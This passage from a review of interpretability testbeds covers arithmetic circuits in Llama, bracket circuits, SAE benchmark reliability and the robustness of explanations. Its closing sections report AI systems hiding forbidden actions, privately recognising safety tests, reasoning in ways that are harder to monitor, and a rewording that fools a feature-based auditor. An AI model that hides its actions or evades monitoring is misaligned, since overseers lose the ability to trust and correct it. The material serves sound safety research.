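Questions about months offer a better test because the small-model algorithm and its main rival produce different intermediate results. Months start again after December, so finding the month six months after August is addition modulo 12. Language models also represent months as a circle. If a large model worked like the one-layer transformer, it would rotate August by half a turn to reach February. With the rival algorithm, it would treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February.

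Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B mainly does the latter. They used distributed alignment search to find the directions that carry the two inputs and the result, and located the calculation in the MLP of layer 18. They then moved the result from one kind of question to another:

- They took the result of "six months after August" and inserted it into ordinary addition problems. The model usually answered 14 or, oddly, 114. Over all the month questions, it gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. The change never made a month more likely.
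- They took the result of 6 + 8 and inserted it into questions about months. The model answered "February". Over all such swaps, it gave the predicted month about as often as it answers month questions correctly without any intervention.

If the model had calculated modulo 12 from the start, the result would contain no trace of the number 14. Sums of 3 and 15 would also give the same result, since both mean March. But inserting the results for these two sums into addition problems produced different numbers.

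The method also explains some of Llama's mistakes. The model often fails on questions such as "twenty months after October". When the team took results from questions the model had answered wrongly and inserted them into addition problems, the correct sum (30 in this example) appeared 63% of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

Llama does have a circle of months, but mostly at the token for the input month, which is the wrong place for this algorithm. The addition takes place at the last token, where the team could not reliably find this circle until layers 22 to 25, well after layer 18. In layer 18 they found circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, both in ordinary sums and in questions about months, weekdays and hours. The model therefore does use circles to add, but their periods suit decimal numbers rather than the calendar.

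Feucht and colleagues traced the calculation to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18. Zeroing them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. Nearly all the neurons that matter for months, weekdays and hours are among the 28.

These neurons also help to reconcile the clock with the bag of heuristics. Many of them look like heuristics individually, such as one that responds when an even number is added to an odd one. But at least in this layer of Llama, they combine into an organised calculation. They fall into groups, each with its own period, and the outputs of a group add up to an arrow that points to the right place on a circle. For "four hours after 18:00", the neurons with period 5 point to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5.

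The study covers only one model and only questions that require addition. It doesn't explain how Llama converts 14 into February. To change the answer by altering only the circles, the researchers had to make the circles ten times their normal size, so the circles may not carry everything that later layers use. Still, the swaps between months and numbers are strong evidence that Llama doesn't directly use addition modulo 12.

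### Brackets in a model trained on ordinary text

Researchers have studied bracket matching in small networks for years and know exactly which variables a correct algorithm needs. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) looked for a bracket circuit in Pythia-1B, a language model trained on general text and code. The model has 144 components, counting all attention heads and MLPs.

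With four types of bracket, the model predicts the right closing bracket only 59.5% of the time. However, 77% of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal at that point. Among the four closing brackets alone, the right one ranks first 86% of the time. The accuracy is therefore low partly because a language model has learned to continue text rather than to finish a string of brackets.

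Ji and colleagues identified a five-stage circuit and checked it on held-out examples. To test whether the model uses variables such as depth, they removed the directions that carry a variable and compared the effect with removing random directions. They had to test the circuit because some trained networks solve bracket tasks without using the method researchers usually expect, which is attending to the most recent open bracket.

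The result shows that a general language model can develop a bracket circuit without training on artificial bracket strings. It is weaker evidence that Pythia-1B uses the same circuit as a small bracket model. Any network that matches brackets of several types has to track which ones are open, so two networks can both represent this information but compute it differently. To compare the mechanisms, researchers would have to match the two circuits stage by stage and run the same interventions on both.

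### Mechanisms during training

A mechanism can also change as a model trains, so a finding from one checkpoint might not apply to the next. Nikankin and colleagues checked this for arithmetic using the public checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, from step 23,000, the earliest they found to be good at it, to the end of training at step 143,000. The heuristics appeared gradually. At each checkpoint, the neurons that still implemented heuristics at the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of what all the heuristics contributed. Switching off the neurons relevant to a problem greatly reduced accuracy at every stage, so the team found no sign that a different mechanism had come first.

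They report similar heuristics in the other models, including the one with 70 billion parameters. This suggests that the mechanism is stable across a tenfold range of sizes, starting at about 6 billion parameters. The comparison includes no models between one layer and that size, the range that testbeds are supposed to cover.

Following a circuit through training by hand takes a lot of work. Ji and colleagues tested a possible shortcut at all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-1B. For each component, they measured how strongly small changes to its weights affect the model's predictions (its weight sensitivity), and compared this with the effect of intervening on the component. Changes in the two measures from one checkpoint to the next were moderately correlated (median 0.51), but much of the correlation came from a trend that affected the whole model. Weight sensitivity is therefore more useful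 for detecting that something is changing than for identifying which component has joined the circuit.

### Induction heads and short convolutions

In Venkatesh's ablations, models of over a billion parameters depended on certain attention heads to continue a repeated sequence, as small models with induction heads do. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite a 2022 study by Olsson and others for the much broader claim that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Continuing a repeated sequence requires only copying, but learning a new task may require other heads that recognise what the examples have in common. A large model could have working induction heads and still rely mainly on something else to learn from examples, so researchers need to test the two abilities separately.

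The small Mamba models that Aryaman Arora and colleagues trained on recall tasks failed without their short convolution. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that removing the convolution from Mamba's successor, Mamba2, reduced its performance on a set of synthetic tasks to the level of gated linear attention, a simpler architecture. Removing it had the same effect in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on real text.

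Convolution matters in both the small recall models and the larger Mamba2, but these comparisons measure only performance. They don't show whether Mamba2 uses its convolution to retrieve answers the way the small models do.

### Predicting how architectures will perform

The convolution result belongs to a larger project in which Allen-Zhu uses synthetic tasks to compare architectures. Comparisons on real text are unreliable at the scale most universities can afford, which is about 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. There, repeating a run with a different random seed can change benchmark scores by 2 to 4%, while architectures may differ by only 1 to 2%. Allen-Zhu designed five tasks, each meant to isolate one ability:

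- Depo tests the depth of reasoning. Given the links A→C, C→B, B→D and D→A in random order, the model has to find, for example, the second item after A, which is B.
- Brevo tests breadth. The model lists everything that an item depends on, in an order that respects the dependencies.
- Capo measures how many facts from invented biographies a model can store per parameter.
- Mano tests calculations with memorised facts, using arithmetic modulo 23.
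- Lano tests whether a model can work out the structure of strings from an ambiguous grammar.

The main result is that Canon layers, which add to each token a weighted sum of the representations of nearby tokens, increased the reasoning depth of transformers by 200 to 400% on the synthetic tasks. With these layers, transformers without any built-in information about word order matched those that use rotary position embeddings, a common way to supply it. Gated linear attention also became competitive with Mamba2.

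In the 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on real text, Canon layers again raised both weaker designs to the level of the stronger ones. Allen-Zhu reports that preliminary results from models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens, agree closely.

On the synthetic tasks, full transformers could reason about twice as deeply as the more efficient architectures, but the prediction that this difference carries over to larger models is harder to confirm. In the 1.3-billion-parameter comparison, every model performed at the level of guessing even on two-step problems, such as finding someone's birth year from the statement that they were born in the same year as someone else. The real-text results therefore support some of the predicted rankings, but they can't show which architecture reasons more deeply.

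Predicting performance this way is much easier than predicting a mechanism. A researcher can add or remove a Canon layer in a model of any size and compare scores, so the experiment is essentially the same at both scales. To compare mechanisms, the researcher first has to find which parts of the large model, if any, correspond to an attention head in the small one. The circuit methods available for this become less precise as models grow. TinySQL, for example, found circuits that took up most of a model's layers.

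### Why some findings carry over

Much larger models also represent numbers as circles, but they use different circles and calculate with them differently. A likely reason is that the small model had only one task. Any set of circles that fits the modulus 113 would do, and nothing else in the model used the result. Llama has to add prices, dates, hours and page numbers, so it makes sense to reuse one method and convert the result afterwards. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama is surprisingly bad at explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 and 24, so it may not have had a better method available for weekdays, months and hours.

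Testbed builders could check this explanation by training one group of small models only on questions about months, and another on months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums together. If the range of tasks explains the difference, the second group should add first and convert later, and swapping results between sums and months should produce the same pattern as in Llama. If even the second group calculates directly modulo 12, the cause is more likely to be size or pretraining on text.

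The form of the input also matters. In all the large-model studies of two-number sums described here, except possibly the one on Claude, each number was a single token. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that Gemma-2-9B splits numbers into digits and must need extra steps to combine them. Nikankin and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not apply to models that do this. The digit streams that Quirke and Barez found may be a better guide to Gemma than rotation, which is the better guide to GPT-J. A small model should therefore receive its input in the same form as the large model it is meant to represent. The experiment with GPT-2 small also suggests giving the small model pretrained token vectors, which takes much less compute than pretraining the whole model.

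How researchers search for a mechanism can also make it seem more universal than it is. Several teams looked for periodic features in language models after others had found them in small networks, and a method that fits waves to activations is more likely to find waves than digit streams. Kantamneni and Tegmark included the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. They tested their helix against alternatives, and it did better on addition. But the month experiment is more convincing because it could have supported either algorithm. An answer of 14 in the addition prompts was evidence for one algorithm, whereas the small model had provided evidence for the other.

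## Does a method's score on a testbed predict its value on a real model?

A testbed can be useful even if its mechanisms never recur in large models, as long as the accuracy of the method being tested doesn't depend much on the kind of model it runs on. A shopkeeper can check a scale with brass weights and then trust it with flour because the scale responds only to weight. Interpretability methods are much more sensitive to the kind of model they run on, so a circuit-finding method's results on models with known circuits may not carry over to a language model that works differently.

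### The argument from easy cases

Gupta and colleagues concede that InterpBench's models are very small and that results on them may not represent larger models. But they argue that a method that can't find the right circuit in these models won't give faithful results on the best language models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a coauthor of that paper, and Chanin argue similarly that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) design that fails on SynthSAEBench, where features are linear by construction, is unlikely to work on a language model, where features may not be linear.

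The argument holds only if the testbed is easier than the real model in every respect that matters to the method. Suppose 20 of 100 methods work on language models, and an easy testbed passes 18 of those 20 and 40 of the other 80.

- Of the 42 methods that fail, 2 work on language models, or 5%. Failure is a good reason to drop a method.
- Of the 58 that pass, 18 work on language models, or 31%. Passing is only modest evidence, since 20% of all the methods work.

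If some peculiarity of the testbed makes half of the 20 good methods fail, then 50 methods fail in total, and 10 of them work on language models. That is 20%, the same share as before the test, so the researcher learns nothing from a failure. These numbers are invented, and neither paper estimates the real ones.

### When the testbed is harder

InterpBench's training may cause the very small gradients that put plain edge attribution patching at a disadvantage. The method could therefore rank low on InterpBench and still do well on ordinary models.

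MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, covers both a known circuit and real language models, so its scores allow a rough test of the argument. The rank correlation between two orderings of the same items is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For the seven circuit-finding methods in the earlier table, the ranking on the known circuit has a correlation of about 0.7 with the ranking on each of the two Qwen2.5-0.5B tasks and about 0 with the ranking on GPT-2 small.

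The difference comes from exact patching, which ranked last on the known circuit and first on GPT-2 small. Without it, the correlation for GPT-2 small would also be about 0.7. So the ranking mostly carries over, but screening methods on the known circuit would have eliminated the best one for GPT-2 small. Seven methods and a single model with a known circuit are too few for a firm conclusion. The scores also measure different things, with the known-circuit score measuring agreement with the true circuit and the GPT-2 small score measuring faithfulness.

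A testbed can also include a difficulty that real models lack. SynthSAEBench gives its features random directions, so a method that interprets one coordinate at a time would fail there. Yet Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that Goodfire pruned the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLPs for each token, and the loss rose by only 2.9%.

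If Cammarata is right, the simplest method available would fail on synthetic data with built-in superposition, even though it works on real models. But Cammarata's claim is about neurons, and researchers often train SAEs on the residual stream, whose coordinates are less likely to line up with features.

The argument from easy cases also depends on what counts as failure. No SAE was perfect in the original SynthSAEBench experiments, but a method may not have to be perfect to be useful. According to Wiblin's introduction to a July 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help, as long as other techniques fill the gaps. By that standard, a design with an F1 of 0.88 on easy data might still be useful. The argument is strongest against methods that do no better than chance.

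### Passing is weaker evidence

A method can score well on a testbed by exploiting something that real models lack. In two of the SAE experiments described earlier, very good synthetic results did not carry over to language models. The TopK SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained lost their large advantage over other designs, and the Matryoshka design that an AI agent had improved showed no clear gain.

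Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using SynthSAEBench to develop and diagnose designs quickly, then confirming the promising ones on language-model benchmarks such as SAEBench, the standard evaluation suite for SAEs. But confirmation on SAEBench is only as reliable as SAEBench's metrics.

### An audit of the metrics

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin used the synthetic data to check those metrics. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so SAEBench relies on indirect signs of quality. Chanin could test three of its metrics on synthetic SAEs:

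- Sparse probing selects the k latents that say most about a concept, such as whether a text is in French, and trains a simple classifier on them. High accuracy with few latents suggests that the SAE has concentrated the concept in those latents.
- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) trains one classifier for each of several related classes, such as four professions. It then switches off the N latents that matter most to one classifier. If that classifier loses 20 points of accuracy and the others lose 5 on average, the score is 15 points.
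- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) trains a classifier on biased data, in which, for example, all the doctors are men and everyone else is a woman. It then switches off the N latents most associated with gender and tests the classifier on balanced data. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, and a classifier trained on unbiased data reaches 90%, SCR has closed half of the gap and the score is 0.5.

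Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, covering five designs at seven sparsity levels, and built a synthetic version of each metric. In the synthetic version of sparse probing, for example, the classifier predicts whether a certain feature, or a combination of two or three, is firing. He also included the perfect artificial SAE described earlier, which he calls an oracle, and three deliberately damaged SAEs.

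The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well the latents' directions match the true features. The table covers only the 35 trained SAEs.

| Metric | Lowest setting | Middle setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (k = 1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features (k = 1, 4, 16) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
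| TPP (N = 10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (N = 10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracks true quality reasonably well, but it can't separate good SAEs from better ones. With k = 16, almost every trained SAE was over 99% accurate on single features, even though their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

At its standard setting of N = 10, TPP did not correlate with MCC and correlated negatively (−0.69) with F1, the other measure of true quality. As a control, Chanin also ran TPP on rare features for which the SAEs were not expected to have latents, so the scores should not have correlated with quality. But they correlated with MCC at 0.42, higher than on the features TPP is supposed to measure.

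At its standard setting, also N = 10, SCR had a correlation of 0.65, but it gave the perfect oracle a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The correlation was −0.31 at N = 50 and −0.64 at N = 500, so better SAEs tended to score worse at those settings. Only a testbed could have revealed the oracle's low score, because nobody can build a perfect SAE for a language model.

### Did the verdicts hold on a language model?

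Chanin also trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2b, for 1.5 billion tokens each, and scored them repeatedly during training. A good metric should generally rise as an SAE improves, and checking this doesn't require knowing the true features.

| Metric and setting | Correlation with MCC on synthetic data | Trend during training on Gemma-2-2b |
|---|---|---|
| TPP, N = 10 | −0.03 | Rises for all four SAEs |
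| TPP, N = 100 | 0.46 | Falls for all four |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.60 | Falls for all four |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.65 | Falls for two |
| SCR, N = 100 | −0.15 | Falls for all four |
| SCR, N = 500 | −0.64 | Falls for all four |

The synthetic and Gemma results match for SCR at large N, but for TPP they differ on which settings are bad. On Gemma, TPP fell during training at the settings where it followed MCC on synthetic data, and rose slightly at the one where it didn't. The paper's summary that TPP worsens with more training is true for N = 50 and above, but not for the standard setting. Chanin advises against using either metric, and there is evidence against both, but the synthetic results would not have predicted where TPP fails on Gemma. One reason may be that comparing finished SAEs is a different test from following one SAE through training.

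The synthetic results also depend on how the data is generated. When Chanin changed how often features fire or how much their magnitudes vary, SCR's correlation with MCC at N = 10 ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, which he takes as further evidence that SCR is unreliable. However, each variant had only five trained SAEs, few enough that large swings can happen by chance. Sparse probing's correlation varied just as widely, from 0.00 to 1.00. Chanin attributes the 0.00 to how MCC changes with sparsity in that variant.

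Noise makes it hard to confirm small improvements on real models. Chanin scored one public SAE for Gemma-2-2b five times with different random seeds. The standard deviation of TPP at N = 10 was 39% of its average. It was about 0.2% for sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. If two SAEs are each scored once on sae-probes, their scores have to differ by at least 0.008 for the difference to be reliable.

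He then compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, training each three times. Only 7 of 34 metrics clearly distinguished the variants. On several others, a different variant scored best in each of the three rounds of training. A small gain on synthetic data could therefore carry over to language models and still be undetectable with most of these metrics.

### What the synthetic data could not check

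Two of SAEBench's metrics have no synthetic version because SynthSAEBench has no text and no model whose answers could change. In automated interpretation, one language model describes a latent in words and another uses the description to predict when the latent will be active. RAVEL tests whether changing latents can alter one attribute of an entity, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

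Chanin tested both metrics on Gemma-2-2b by damaging an existing SAE. One damaged version kept the latents' activations but shuffled the directions they write back into the model. The other had random weights and about as many active latents as the original.

| Metric | Intact SAE | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
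| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |

Sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretation can't detect shuffled directions because they depend only on when latents are active. Yet sparse probing correlated well with MCC, which measures only directions, probably because an SAE that learns good directions in ordinary training also learns to detect features well. Someone who wants to edit a model with an SAE can't rely on a high probing score alone, even from sae-probes, the metric Chanin prefers. TPP and SCR, the two metrics he rejects, do detect shuffled directions.

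### Several circuits can explain the same behaviour

InterpBench scores a method against one correct circuit, but an ordinary model may have several. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept the networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from algorithms instead of circuits, several algorithms passed the causal tests for the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

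An invented network shows how this can happen. It has to output 1 if exactly one of its inputs, x and y, is 1, and it has four neurons:

a = ReLU(x − y), b = ReLU(y − x), c = ReLU(x + y), d = ReLU(x + y − 1)

The network outputs 1 whenever ½(a + b) + ½(c − 2d) is above 0.25. Both a + b and c − 2d equal 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. If a researcher zero-ablates c and d, the sum is 0.5 or 0, so every answer is still right. The same is true if the researcher ablates a and b instead. The two circuits are equally small and have a recovered accuracy of 100%, but the one using a and b computes whether the inputs differ, while the one using c and d counts the ones and subtracts 2 if both inputs are 1.

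InterpBench's strictness loss would penalise this redundancy. If a and b are the intended circuit, the loss pushes c and d towards constant values, leaving only one correct circuit. A high score on InterpBench therefore shows that a method can find a circuit when there is only one, but not which circuit it will return when there are several, or whether it will reveal that others exist.

Méloux and colleagues could list all the explanations only because the networks were tiny, so the number of alternatives in a language model is unknown. They point to a framework that validates explanations by several complementary criteria. For a testbed, this could mean building models with two known circuits for the same task and scoring methods on whether they find both.

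### Explanations that change with the wording

Testbed scores are usually averages over many inputs, but an auditor of a language model may need the explanation of a single prompt to be right. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tests whether explanations change when a prompt is reworded. In its main example, the most active features for a sentence about growing a pathogen describe biological cultures. After a minor rewording, the most active features describe workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would approve a request that should have been refused.

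They studied SAEs and transcoders for five families of language models and compared the 20 most active latents before and after rewording a sentence. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of latents in both lists divided by the number in at least one. If the lists share 16 latents, 24 are in at least one, and the index is 0.67. When they replaced a single word with a synonym, the average index across layers was between 0.37 and 0.79, depending on the model and the type of dictionary. When a language model paraphrased the sentence, the index fell to between 0.13 (about 5 of 20 latents shared) and 0.54.

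Some of these changes may be correct, because rewording affects the model too. GPT-2 predicted a different next word after 21% of the single-word replacements. Ladner and Althoff therefore also looked at the reconstruction itself. For a set of activations around the original one, they wanted the smallest δ for which

‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ

holds for every activation h in the set. The norm on the left is the largest error in any single coordinate. Searching for bad cases gives a lower bound on δ, and a formal verifier proves an upper bound. In GPT-2, both bounds rose in later layers, so the SAEs really do become less accurate there and the verifier's caution can't be the whole explanation.

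Training an SAE with the verifier in mind reduced the proven upper bound by about 90%. Even so, the verifier could guarantee for only 2 or 3 of the top 20 latents that they would stay active. Such guarantees are probably too pessimistic, because the set of activations they cover fills in the space between examples and so includes some that no sentence produces. They also apply to only one layer at a time, since verifiers can't yet handle a whole language model.

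These results show a kind of failure that an average score can hide, but they don't prove that interpretation is impossible, despite the paper's title. Synthetic data could help because researchers can check whether the true features changed. They could alter SynthSAEBench activations slightly and count how often the latents change when the features don't, which would separate errors in the SAE from real changes in the input.

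### Known mechanisms or practical use?

Martian, a company that offers a million-dollar prize for interpretability research, wants more benchmarks in which the mechanism is known. It argues that researchers too often judge a new method by hand-picked examples or by comparison with other weak interpretability methods. When the mechanism is known, researchers can check whether a method recovers the real causal structure or just produces something plausible. Martian also asks for studies that measure how well findings on toy models predict the behaviour of larger ones, because it considers an explanation that fails outside the cases it came from hardly better than treating the model as a black box.

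Martian wants to judge methods by their practical value as well as against known mechanisms. It asks whether they help with tasks such as finding backdoors, and whether they beat simple alternatives like prompting or a linear probe. It favours research on code-writing models partly because researchers can apply both standards to them. Programs have precise rules and intermediate states that researchers can inspect, and many people use code-writing models for real work.

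Google DeepMind's interpretability team puts practical use first. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes measuring progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for real safety problems and give quick feedback. It also advises researchers to try simple methods first and design new ones only when those have failed. By that standard, a good testbed score would not be enough to justify a complex method if a simpler one worked. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda names as an influence Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised its safety tests as tests.

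Anthropic's reasons are more urgent. Lindsey says the company's team now favours research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers may therefore need to monitor activations as well as text. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. Work on small artificial models is harder to justify on this timescale unless it improves the tools investigators already use.

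Anthropic judges natural language autoencoders mainly by their usefulness. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that Claude sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so, and the team corroborated this with independent methods. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post criticising the pragmatic approach, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the describing model can make up thoughts.

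Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. AI agents that used the descriptions investigated it more successfully than agents with other tools. This test is practical and has a known answer, because the model's builders know what they planted in it. Martian recommends similar tests, in which a method has to recover secret knowledge from a model. These tests are more realistic than InterpBench, but they check only whether an investigator reaches the right conclusion, which is possible even with a wrong account of the mechanism.

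The audit of SAE metrics is a good reason to test on both synthetic data and real models. SCR measures something practical, the removal of a bias, but synthetic data showed that it can penalise a perfect SAE. Sparse probing did well on the same data, and its flaw, that it ignores directions, only showed up in a test with a damaged SAE on a real model. For circuit methods, researchers could extend the rough comparison based on MIB by running all thirteen algorithms in CircuitKIT on InterpBench's 86 models and on language models of several sizes. The rank correlations would directly measure how well a score on a known circuit predicts faithfulness on a real model.
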